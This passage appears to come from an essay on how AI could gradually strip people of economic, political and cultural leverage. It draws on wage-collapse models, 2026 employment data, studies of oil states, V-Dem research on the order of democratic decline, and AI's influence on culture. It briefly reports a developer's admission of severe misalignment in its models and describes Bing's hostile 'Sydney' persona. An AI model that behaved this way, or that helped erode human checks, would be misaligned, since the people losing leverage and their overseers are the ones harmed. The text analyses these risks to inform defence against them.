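Anthropic has asked for something firmer than voluntary restraint. In June it said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI, Scientific American reported. In August it called for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace. A company that stopped would then be at less of a disadvantage, because its rivals would have to stop too.

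Even with coordination, someone would still have to recognise when to stop. In September Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed. It has since added tests for those behaviours, but says that finding the most worrying ones before release remains difficult. A developer could therefore keep its promise in good faith and still release a dangerous model because its reviewers missed the danger.

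## Work, wages and spending

A company that stops checking its AI's output may still need people to do other work and to buy what it sells. Those needs protect people even if the company does not care about them, because workers can resign or strike and customers can buy elsewhere.

In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. The percentages overlap because the first divides GDP by who earns it and the second by what it buys. Kulveit and colleagues took both figures from sources published by 2024. Labour's share had barely changed over the previous century.

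These shares are only a rough guide to leverage. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny share of GDP, but they can close a country's airports.

### Three kinds of leverage

Labour leverage is the ability to withhold work, and its strength depends on the cost of replacing the worker. Suppose a firm pays a clerk $60,000 a year for work that is worth $90,000 to it. If nobody else can do the job, her resignation would cost the firm $30,000 a year. Once an AI system can do the same work for $65,000 a year, her resignation would cost the firm only $5,000 a year, so she has lost five sixths of her leverage even though her job and pay haven't changed.

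Consumer leverage is the ability to withhold money. Most people get their money from work, so consumer leverage should weaken after labour leverage does, though savings, pensions and state benefits could delay this for years. It could also weaken among people who still have plenty to spend. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might influence more purchases by recommending products, and a shopper who accepts every recommendation has little influence over what firms make.

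Ownership leverage comes from owning capital, such as the machines, buildings and software that firms use in production. Owners receive profits and can sell their shares or replace a company's managers. This leverage does not depend on wages and could grow as workers lose theirs.

The likely order therefore differs between people, though any ranking of safeguards is an inference. Someone who lives on wages would probably lose labour leverage first and consumer leverage soon after, and may have no ownership leverage to lose. A retired person with a pension fund has already given up labour leverage but could keep consumer and ownership leverage for much longer.

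Workers could lose influence without losing income. For example, if an economy's output grows from 100 to 300 while labour's share falls from 60 to 20 per cent, workers' total income stays at 60.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 20% |
| Labour income | 60 | 60 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 240 |

If prices and the number of workers stay the same, workers can buy as much as before. But their share of the economy has fallen by two thirds, so firms have much less reason to make what workers want.

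Prices may rise for things that nobody can produce more of, such as land. Suppose total income grows from 100 to 300 while workers' income stays at 60, and workers and owners each spend a tenth of their income on land. Total spending on land rises from 10 to 30, so its price triples. Workers still spend 6, which now pays for 20 per cent of the land instead of 60. A machine economy could therefore price people out of land and energy, as Duvenaud fears, even if wages do not fall.

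### How wages could rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to perform them. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of any one holds back overall production.

In this model, automation pushes wages up by letting firms use plentiful machines for more of the work, which raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also pushes wages down by crowding people into fewer tasks, which makes their labour less scarce. Wages rise at first because the productivity gain is larger, then fall once the effect of crowding exceeds it.

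Labour stays scarcer than capital as long as

*K*/*L* > *Φ*/(1 − *Φ*)

where *K* is the amount of capital, *L* is the amount of labour and *Φ* is the share of tasks that machines can do. Past that point, some people have to work alongside machines on tasks that either could do, so a unit of labour earns only what a unit of capital earns.

In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and the tasks are strong complements. The values below follow from their equations, with overall productivity set to 1.

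| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage peaks when machines can do about 82 per cent of tasks. By the time they can do 91 per cent, it has fallen by about 85 per cent, even though only people can do the rest. Output rises throughout. Labour's share starts far above the real figure because capital is so abundant in this illustration, so the pattern matters more than the levels.

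The table holds the amount of capital fixed. In a real economy, higher profits would encourage investment, and more capital would make labour scarcer relative to capital again. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and investment, and they simulate it from a starting point where labour receives 66 per cent of output. If AI can do every task within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. A burst of automation that leaves many hard tasks unautomated also makes wages collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 per cent a year, wages rise indefinitely.

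Even that last result holds only if firms can build more of everything they need. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages in the slow scenario peak after about ten years. A wage collapse is therefore one of several possible outcomes in their model, depending mainly on how fast automation proceeds and whether any tasks remain too hard for machines.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that once AI can do all economically valuable work, wages move towards the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of GDP approaches zero. That share can shrink towards zero without wages falling. Suppose 10 units of computing power could do the work of the entire human workforce. If the economy has 90 units, people do a tenth of the total work and earn a tenth of the income. If computing power grows to 990 units, people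 earn a hundredth of the income for the same work at the same wage.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth cannot do without, from supplementary work, which it can. In his account, AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, but he does not expect everyone to lose their jobs, because people may keep some of the supplementary work. Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated", because it matters too little to future growth. This would weaken labour's leverage, since a strike by people whose work is not essential for growth may inconvenience their customers but will not bring the economy to a halt.

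Rising wages could hide the approaching loss because they look the same in Korinek and Suh's good and bad scenarios. A government that watched only wages would see them reach a record just before they collapsed. Average wages could be even more misleading. In a version of the model where workers have different skills, a shrinking group of stars earns more and more while most people's work loses value, so a few very high salaries could keep the average up. Labour's share of output would give an earlier warning in the illustration above, where it falls from 99 to 84 per cent while the wage is still rising. But that warning would be ambiguous, because labour's share also falls a little in the scenario where wages never collapse.

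### Anticipatory disinvestment

People may stop learning a job before AI can do it. When people and firms expect AI to take over some kind of work, they have less reason to spend money on training humans to do it. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

Suppose a course costs $40,000, including lost earnings, and raises a graduate's pay by $5,000 a year. It pays for itself in eight years. A student who expects AI to take over the work after six years would expect to lose $10,000 by enrolling, so she does something else, even if the forecast is wrong. If many students do the same, employers find fewer trained people and have more reason to buy AI, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

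A shortage of trained people would also raise their pay, which Kulveit and colleagues leave out of their account of this cycle. If the course came to add $7,000 a year to a student's pay, the student would earn an extra $42,000 over six years and could sensibly enrol. Higher pay should therefore slow the cycle, unless AI arrives too quickly or is already cheap enough to limit what employers will pay.

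Firms invest in skill as well. Lambert and Schindler (2026) explain in *The Broken Ladder* that a firm hires a beginner partly for the value of the experienced worker she may become. A firm that expects to need fewer experienced workers has less reason to hire beginners.

Between June and August 2026, Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms about their plans. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced staff. The expected drop for experienced staff contradicted Rost and Stephany's prediction that firms would hire more of them to work with AI.

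In an experiment within the survey, Rost and Stephany randomly assigned managers to imagine needing more capacity either for standardised work, such as maintaining data, or for work that requires professional judgement. Managers in the second group were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Managers apparently still want people with judgement, but they are more willing to automate the simple work through which beginners have traditionally acquired it. They may behave differently when they have a real vacancy to fill.

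If firms do stop training beginners, a profession could end up with too few experienced members to train their successors, like the court with too few judges. Its members could still threaten to strike, but they would be unable to prevent the eventual loss of their labour leverage.

### What the 2026 employment data show

US payroll records show a problem for beginners but no general loss of jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent across the sample and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

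Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. The gap had been 15 per cent in the data to July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, so someone who already had a job might not have noticed it. Firms also adjusted the number of jobs more than base pay, which is another reason not to rely on wages as a warning.

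Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and some of it predates ChatGPT. It is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

Remote work is a competing explanation. It makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, and it is most common in the same office jobs that are most exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analysed the two exposures separately, a difference of two standard deviations between occupations in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same analysis, the effect of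 remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The timing also favours remote work as the original cause. David Deming, a Harvard economist quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. But he also links the two explanations. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in his newsletter Forked Lightning, he suggests that remote work split junior jobs into routine pieces that machines could later handle.

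Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists after they control for remote work. They also find that young workers' employment fell mainly where people use AI to replace human tasks, a pattern we would not expect if remote work were the cause. Their data run to June 2026, whereas Lambert and Schindler's stop in 2025. Lambert and Schindler also measure the share of new hires who are junior, not the number of young people in work. Both findings could therefore be correct. Remote work may have started the decline and AI may have prolonged it, but the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

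In a September 2026 working paper cited by Rost and Stephany, Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent US college graduates. This is consistent with the payroll study, because a graduate who cannot get a programming job and becomes a waiter is not unemployed. According to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), 5.6 per cent of recent graduates were unemployed in the second quarter of 2026 and 42 per cent were underemployed, meaning that they worked in jobs that do not usually require a degree. Underemployment has causes besides AI, so the 42 per cent figure does not measure AI's effect.

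The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not the cause of the weak job market, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed occupations. US survey data in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) weaken that argument. They show that employment in exposed occupations fell among young workers without degrees, while the number of graduates in those occupations rose. Unemployment among those graduates also rose, so they did not simply gain what the others lost.

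These studies suggest that labour leverage has not failed across the economy, but it may have begun to weaken for people looking for their first job. The studies measure jobs, vacancies and pay, which are only indirect evidence of leverage. A more direct test would compare strikes in occupations with high and low exposure to AI, to see whether employers have become slower to settle where AI could do much of the work.

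### Comparative advantage, new tasks and ownership

The standard economic argument that people will always find work rests on comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than people at everything has limited computing power, and using it for one task means giving up another, so it makes sense to leave some tasks to people. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this idea in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* through a comparison with ants, which might have something to trade with people despite being small and weak.

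Suppose an hour of computing can earn $1,000 in drug design or translate ten pages of text. Each page it translates then means giving up $100 from drug design, so a human translator can find work if she charges less than $100 a page. If better software lets the same hour of computing translate 1,000 pages, she has to charge less than $1 a page. She can still find work at that price, but it may not pay enough to live on.

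Restrepo's result formalizes this limit on pay and shows why a worker can have a job but no leverage. If her wage equals the cost of the computing power that could replace her, the client loses nothing when she refuses to work.

Past technologies created jobs that nobody had imagined, which is another reason for optimism, but AI may be able to do the new jobs too. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job usually recombines old tasks. Writing instructions for an AI system, for example, is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether it is good enough. If AI can already do each of those tasks, it may be able to do the new job as soon as it exists.

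This reply depends on AI eventually being able to do all the small tasks. If some always remain too hard for AI, new jobs can continue to include them, and history would be a better guide than Korinek and Suh's more pessimistic scenarios. Society could also reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even after AI can do everything. The leverage of people in these jobs would rest on custom and law, because they would depend on others continuing to prefer or require a human.

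People could also keep their influence by owning the AI systems, as Wiblin suggested to Duvenaud. In the earlier example, income from capital grows from 40 to 240. Workers who start with no capital would need half of that, or 120, to keep receiving 60 per cent of total income. They could acquire the capital gradually through savings and pension funds, but that becomes harder once their wages are a small part of the economy. A government could give them the money or the shares, though they would then depend on the government.

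Widespread ownership might preserve people's spending power better than their control over companies. In one of Kulveit and colleagues' more extreme scenarios, financial markets move too quickly for people to participate meaningfully. Owners might then hand their investment decisions to AI and approve its advice without understanding it, like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. They would still receive the profits and could spend them as they liked, but shareholders who cannot tell good advice from bad would struggle to change what their companies do.

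## Votes, taxes, courts and armed forces

People who lose their wages can still ask the state for support, and in a democracy they can vote for it. A government needs people to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and staff its offices and courts. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep states responsive. AI could weaken this dependence without any change to the constitution or voting system.

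### Taxpayers

A government that depends on taxing its people loses revenue when they do badly. Suppose it raises 100 a year, 80 from taxes on wages and purchases and 20 from taxes on company profits. A crackdown that made people work and spend 10 per cent less would cost it 8 per cent of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies' profits later bring in 280 and taxes on wages and purchases only 20, the same crackdown would cost it less than 1 per cent.

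By then the government would also have less financial reason to pay for schools or encourage human invention. Parliament would still vote on the budget and people might still file tax returns, but the public would have lost the leverage it had when the government needed its money.

A few AI companies might be easier to tax than millions of people, most of whom have to cooperate for the system to work. But if those companies supplied most of a state's income, they would have much more leverage over it, so their owners could gain the influence that ordinary taxpayers had lost.

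Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution, the obvious remedy for lost wages, could weaken people's political position. If the state pays people an income out of AI profits, they depend on it for money and it no longer needs their taxes. A government could then threaten to stop paying its critics.

### What oil money does to democracy

Rentier states offer a partial test of Duvenaud's claim that governments treat their people well because they need them. A government with oil money can tax lightly, which gives people less reason to get involved in politics, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the wealthy.

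*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, inside and outside the Middle East. It found tentative support for three explanations: oil-rich governments used low taxes and generous spending to reduce demands for democracy, they could afford more repression, and oil wealth failed to draw people into the industrial and service jobs that tend to make them more politically active.

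Comparing countries with one another makes it hard to separate the effect of oil from other differences between, say, Saudi Arabia and Denmark. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over time, using data from as early as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and some results suggested that they became less so.

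Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that this long view hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had taken much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Andersen and Ross found that after governments gained control of the money, oil wealth did hinder transitions to democracy.

If this finding is right, oil affects politics when the revenue reaches the government, and the same might be true of AI profits. But the finding is about autocracies that fail to become democratic. It is much weaker evidence that an established democracy would decay once its revenue stopped coming from its citizens.

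Norway does not fit the expectation of such decay, because its democracy survived the oil. It had parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for both men and women from 1913, more than half a century before the discovery of its first major oil field in 1969. Norway pays its petroleum income into a state investment fund, and a fiscal rule limits how much the government spends from it each year.

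Norway shows that new revenue need not corrupt an old democracy, especially one that makes rules for the money early. However, Norwegians kept working, paying substantial taxes and serving in the armed forces, so the state still depended on them. AI could remove several kinds of dependence at once, which oil did not do in Norway or even in Saudi Arabia.

### Soldiers and police who can refuse

A ruler who wants to clear a square or stop a transfer of power needs people to carry out the order, and they may refuse. In August 1991, members of Alpha, an elite unit of the Soviet security service, refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed.

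Soldiers and police can restrain a government even if it never orders them to harm the public. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot safely do too much harm to the part of the population its forces come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does.

AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could reduce the number of people a ruler needs to carry out a crackdown. Suppose a crackdown takes 10,000 soldiers and police, and only 2 per cent of a force of 100,000 would obey every order. The ruler can rely on 2,000 people, which is too few. If machines cut the number she needs to 1,000, she has twice as many as she needs, even though the force is no more obedient than before.

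In this example, refusal by soldiers and police would still protect people if the crackdown needed 5,000 or even 3,000 of them, but not once the number fell to 2,000. The safeguard could therefore seem sound through most of the automation and then fail abruptly. Soldiers would still swear an oath, and military law would still forbid them to obey clearly unlawful orders, but a ruler would no longer need the soldiers who took those duties seriously.

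Autonomous weapons programmed to refuse unlawful orders might do so more reliably than frightened conscripts, but the government that owned the weapons would probably also control their software.

A democratic government could bring about this situation without wanting to use force at home. It might automate its army only to keep up with a foreign rival, but the next government would inherit an army that depends on fewer people agreeing to follow orders.

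### Officials and judges

Laws leave much to the judgment of the people who apply them. An official can delay an improper instruction, ask for it in writing or resign, and a judge can rule that a minister has exceeded her powers.

AI systems that a government controls would not object on principle, take bribes or build their own power bases. Citizens would welcome the end of bribery, but they would lose the protection of officials who refuse to take part in an abuse.

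There is some evidence that this protection matters. *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* (Friesen and Riedl, 2025) records 1,170 attacks on democracy by elected governments in 14 countries, and any resistance to them. Courts were the most effective resisters, followed by the civil service, with civil society and mass protest third. *Resisting democratic backsliding* (Riedl, 2025), which draws on 28 cases since 2000, estimates that full mobilisation of the judiciary raises the chance of blocking an attack by more than 50 percentage points. This figure may overstate what judges achieve, since they may be most willing to resist where democracy is already healthier.

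Friesen and Riedl found that courts, legislators and officials resisted more often and more successfully when the ruling party had only a minority of seats in the legislature. Their resistance was weak when the party had a majority, and almost disappeared when it had a supermajority, which may be enough to change the constitution.

The civil service could stop being a check on a government even if the government never attacks it. If a ministry automates its benefits office to save money, it also removes the staff who might one day have refused to cut off the government's opponents. No minister has to intend this, so there may be no unlawful act for a court to strike down.

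Judges should be harder to replace than benefits staff, because constitutions usually protect their positions. But they could still lose influence in practice by relying on AI to interpret the law and draft their judgments. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that legislation written by AI could become too complex for people to understand without AI. A citizen could then keep the right to sue, and a judge could still hear the case and sign the ruling, even if neither could check the reasoning behind it.

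### Protest under surveillance

Protest puts pressure on a government by disrupting the economy, by showing others how many people share a grievance and, as a last resort, by threatening revolution. AI could make protests less disruptive to the economy by doing the protesters' work. It could also help the police find the organisers.

China provides earlier evidence about the police. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) combined data on unrest since the early 2010s with records of local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI, and found that unrest led local governments to buy more of it. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, they used changes in the weather, which affect how likely people are to protest. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had previously bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

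This is better evidence than a comparison of places with and without cameras, because the weather does not depend on local politics. It supports the claim that AI can weaken protest under an authoritarian government, but it does not show that a state could predict and prevent almost all unrest, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, or that the effect would be as large in a country with independent courts and newspapers.

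The same study found that companies with government contracts went on to produce more new software for both the state and commercial customers. Government spending on controlling protest may therefore have helped fund better AI.

Losing protest would also weaken the courts. According to Riedl, protests and civil society groups seldom block an attack on democracy directly, but they often push institutions to act. In Malawi, Zambia and Benin, for example, civil society groups brought lawsuits that allowed judges to rule in favour of democracy. If surveillance frightened these groups into silence, judges might remain as independent as before but hear fewer such cases.

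### Why elections might outlast what supports them

Voting depends less than the other safeguards on people being useful. Pensioners do little paid work and cannot strike, yet politicians court them because they vote. Their influence is a serious objection to the idea that governments respond only to people they need, and it suggests that voters could protect themselves after AI had taken their jobs.

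An election removes a government only if officials count the votes honestly, judges enforce the result and soldiers refuse to keep the loser in office. Pensioners may not do these jobs themselves, but they rely on people who do. If AI systems under the government's control replaced those people, everyone's vote would become less secure.

A government in that position might still hold elections, because they are fairly cheap, they give the winner legitimacy, and abolishing them would be an obvious provocation. Politicians might keep their offices but lose much of their control. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. People would still choose between candidates, but their choice would have less effect on what the state did.

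Voters would have their best chance to prevent this while elections still worked. They could insist on human judges and soldiers, or decide early who should control the revenue from AI, much as Norway made rules for its oil money. That assumes they see the danger in time and that AI has not already changed what they believe or want.

If the argument is right, the outward features of elections, such as the right to vote, should outlast the independence of the people who run them. No study has tested this on an automated state, because no such state exists yet. The closest evidence comes from democracies that declined for reasons other than automation.

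### The order in which democracies have declined

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) asks experts to rate political institutions worldwide. The V-Dem working paper *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) used these ratings to study the order in which democratic institutions declined.

The sample contains all 69 completed episodes of substantial democratic decline that V-Dem identified between 1900 and 2021. Democracy broke down in 62 of them and survived in seven. The sample excludes 12 episodes that were still under way.

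They examined 31 indicators of three kinds of accountability. A government's horizontal accountability is to other state bodies, such as courts and the legislature, its diagonal accountability is to the media and civil society, and its vertical accountability is to voters, through elections and political parties. They found that horizontal accountability tended to decline first, then diagonal and finally vertical. Following the political scientist Juan Linz, they had expected diagonal accountability to decline first.

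The method compares every pair of indicators, each rated from 0 to 4. For example, if party freedom was rated higher than judicial independence in more than half of the observations, the researchers inferred that judicial independence had declined earlier. An indicator's score is the number of other indicators usually rated above it minus the number usually rated below it, so a high score suggests an early decline. The researchers counted repeated years with identical ratings only once so that long periods without change would not dominate the result.

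The averages below follow from the figures they published for each indicator.

| Accountability to | Indicators | Average rating, all episodes (0 to 4) | Average score, breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other state bodies (horizontal) | 7 | 2.4 | 13.6 |
| Media and civil society (diagonal) | 13 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Voters (vertical) | 11 | 3.4 | −12.3 |

Individual indicators vary considerably around these averages. In the episodes that ended in breakdown, harassment of journalists scored 22, almost as high as the legislature's oversight of the executive, at 23. Among the election indicators, the right to vote scored −24 and multiparty elections −23, but voting irregularities scored 13 and the independence of the election authority 5. We would expect this pattern if elections kept their outward form after becoming less fair.

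A weakness in all these results is that the method infers the order of decline from the indicators' levels instead of measuring when each one fell. Suppose legislative oversight stays at 2 throughout an episode while press freedom falls from 4 to 3. Because oversight is always lower, the method would treat it as the first to decline, even though it never declined.

In the table, the kinds of accountability with the lowest ratings are also the ones that appear to decline first. An early decline would lower the average rating, but so would a low starting point. Sato and colleagues found no substantial difference in starting values between historical periods. This helps with comparisons between periods, but courts and legislatures may still have started with lower ratings than elections. A stronger test would record the year in which each indicator first fell by a set amount from its own starting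 level.

The timing of the ratings could also make elections appear to decline later than they do. V-Dem rates election-specific indicators only in years with a national election, so those for the United States did not change in 2025. In the working paper, the researchers carried several election ratings forward between elections. A government could therefore undermine the next election for years before any damage appeared in these ratings.

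The sample is a broad mix that includes military coups and the German occupations of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway in 1940. An invading army dismantles a democracy differently from an elected leader. The episodes since 1994 are more relevant because they more often involve elected governments that weaken institutions step by step. In those episodes, horizontal and vertical accountability declined earlier than in previous periods, and diagonal accountability declined later.

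A country's history also seems to affect the order. Sato and colleagues conclude that decline tends to start with the media and civil society in countries with more experience of democracy. Their scores support the weaker claim that diagonal accountability declined earlier in those countries than in newer democracies. Its average score there was still only 5.0, compared with 12.9 for horizontal accountability.

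The order of decline was similar whether democracy broke down or survived. However, legislative oversight, legislative investigations and the independence of the election authority appeared to decline earlier in the episodes that ended in breakdown, which could make them useful warning signs. Democracy survived in only seven episodes, so a few unusual countries could have produced this difference.

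The main result was similar when the researchers required one indicator to stand above another in two thirds of observations, and when they counted every year separately. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), a later version, covers 63 episodes from 1900 to 2022 and reports the same overall order. None of these checks solves the problem of inferring change from levels.

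### Studies that find a different order

Riedl reports that governments usually attack the media and civil society before they attack institutions. About two thirds of the attacks in her data were on targets such as the media, civil society and civil liberties. Attacks on courts, legislatures and electoral systems were rarer but more severe.

Her finding could be compatible with that of Sato and colleagues, because the first safeguard to be attacked may not be the first to fail. A newspaper may survive years of harassment, while a single law that lets the government choose the judges can disable a court. Friesen and Riedl say that the many attacks on social groups gradually weaken their ability to resist, but that the key moments of decline come when the executive takes over the legislature or the courts. The courts might therefore be the first safeguard to stop working even if the media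 are attacked first.

Event data also have weaknesses. The researchers relied partly on news sources, and journalists may be more likely to report a colleague's arrest than a change in court procedure. They also chose cases where they had already judged the leader to be undermining democracy.

In *Patterns of democratic backsliding in third-wave democracies*, Wunsch and Blanchard (2022) followed 79 countries that had become democratic since 1974 and grouped those with similar histories. They concluded that backsliding has "no universal template". They used V-Dem ratings, so their different result cannot be due simply to a different source.

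In one group, the decline in eight countries was almost entirely in diagonal accountability, while their elections and institutional checks remained reasonably strong. Serbia declined in all three kinds of accountability at nearly the same time, from 2012. Another 35 of the 79 countries were broadly stable, though many of them at a low level of democracy. The average order of decline across countries may therefore be a poor guide to any particular country.

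The aspect of democracy that has declined most also varies by place in recent V-Dem results. *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) identifies freedom of expression as the hardest-hit aspect worldwide, with declines in 44 countries in 2025. In the United States, the worst-affected aspect was the legislature's constraints on the executive, which fell to their lowest level in over 100 years, according to a summary of the report by the campaign group Democracy Without Borders. Neither result shows the full order of decline, because the aspect that declined most may not have declined first.

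Some political scientists doubt the ratings. Little and Meng suggest that experts have become more pessimistic as talk of democratic decline has spread. Knutsen and colleagues looked for this bias in V-Dem's data and found no evidence of it. Friesen and Riedl, who describe the dispute, say the bias is impossible to rule out completely.

Better methods may help. Morrison, Lundstedt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chains in Episodes of Democratization* that existing quantitative methods cannot properly analyse changes that unfold in many stages across many variables. They propose a method that identifies long chains of simultaneous changes and use it to study how autocracies become more democratic. Applying it to democratic decline would be a natural next step.

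### Ambitious leaders and automation

Even a perfectly measured order of failure would need care when applied to AI, because leaders choose which safeguards to attack. A leader who wants more power has reason to weaken the court or legislature that could stop her next move. Automation would weaken a safeguard wherever machines could cheaply replace the people behind it, whether or not those people were obstructing anyone. A benefits office might therefore lose its human discretion long before the constitutional court did, although the court would matter more to an ambitious leader.

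None of the 31 indicators measures a government's dependence on taxpayers or soldiers' willingness to refuse orders, so the V-Dem sequence cannot show whether these safeguards would fail before or after elections. The sequence also comes entirely from states that still needed people to work, fight and govern. Even in the states that became very repressive, rulers had to keep enough people on their side to run the country.

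Gradual change could also provoke less resistance. A leader who packs a court gives her opponents an event to protest against and a decision to challenge. If a ministry replaces its staff with AI over ten years, no single day may seem important enough to protest, and researchers who count attacks on democracy might record nothing.

The part of the historical pattern most likely to recur is that elections continue to be held after they have become less effective. Ambitious leaders and automated states would both have reasons to keep elections, since holding them takes little effort and abolishing them would attract attention. The mechanisms also suggest that officials would lose their discretion fairly early, that governments would depend less on taxpayers as wages shrank as a share of the economy, and that soldiers would lose their power to refuse orders later but more suddenly. This order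 is an inference, and a country that automated its army before its civil service could reverse part of it.

Automation could also make an ambitious leader more dangerous. In the past, such a leader had to overcome judges, officials and soldiers, which gave opponents time to organise. A leader who took office after AI had replaced many of those people would need less cooperation and might be able to disable several safeguards at once.

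## Beliefs, values and relationships

Voters can use an election to protect themselves only if they see a danger and want to avoid it. Strikes, lawsuits and protests also begin with people who think something is wrong. If AI changed what people believe and want, it could weaken all of these safeguards while elections, unions and courts stayed intact.

### How dependence on people limits harmful ideas

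Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They treat ideas as competing for people who will hold them and pass them on. Some ideas, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or through coercion, but even these have always depended on people. A community that adopted a ruinous idea tended to lose out to other communities, and the idea usually disappeared with it.

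The Shakers, a Christian sect that began in the 18th century, show how an idea can run short of believers. They forbade sex, so they could grow only through converts and adopted children, and they have shrunk from several thousand members to a handful.

This protection is crude, because an idea can do enormous harm without destroying the community that holds it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that ideologies have driven people to murder and genocide. People also guide culture deliberately, through education, criticism and decisions about what to publish, but the values that inform these choices come from the same culture.

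### How AI could loosen the limit

AI can write a story, choose who sees it and discuss it with the reader afterwards. People used to do all three jobs, so an idea that harmed them also made them less able to spread it.

Suppose that 100 people hold a harmful belief, and each year they convert 5 others while 8 of them abandon the belief or are ruined by it. The number of believers falls by 3 per cent. If AI systems persuade another 6 people a year, the number rises by 3 per cent instead, even though the belief is just as harmful to each person. In a more extreme case, AI systems could keep passing the belief among themselves after it had ruined everyone who held it.

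AI could also generate and test new ideas faster than people learn to resist them. The public took years to grow wary of spam and online radicalisation. Kulveit and colleagues call such defences cultural "antibodies" and expect people to need new ones against convincing fake videos and charming artificial partners. Avoiding AI may also become harder as more of culture passes through it.

One proposed early example of an idea suited to AI is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online and journalists wrote about it, so descriptions of it entered the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Sahoo (2026) concludes in *Memetic Capture* that AI training rather than humans spread the pattern. That goes too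 far, because users deliberately drew Sydney out and publicised it, and AI companies now usually modify their products to prevent such behaviour.

People still influence which AI systems succeed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that humans select among algorithms, so their preferences shape how machines behave. Whether AI is an independent participant in culture is also disputed. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans argue that large AI models are closer to markets or the printing press than to intelligent agents, because they reorganise what people have already made.

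Even an idea that existed only in AI systems would need someone to pay for the computers and electricity. As long as that money came from human customers, ruining too many of them would reduce it. The limit on how much culture can harm people could therefore start to weaken early, but it would probably not disappear until AI no longer depended on a human economy. This is an inference, and people could still suffer a great deal of harm before then.

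### Whether disempowerment begins with culture

Sahoo calls culture "the entry point of the disempowerment spiral". His argument has four steps:

1. Culture shapes what people want.
2. AI changes culture.
3. People whose wants have changed do not feel that they have lost anything.
4. They therefore do not defend the other safeguards.

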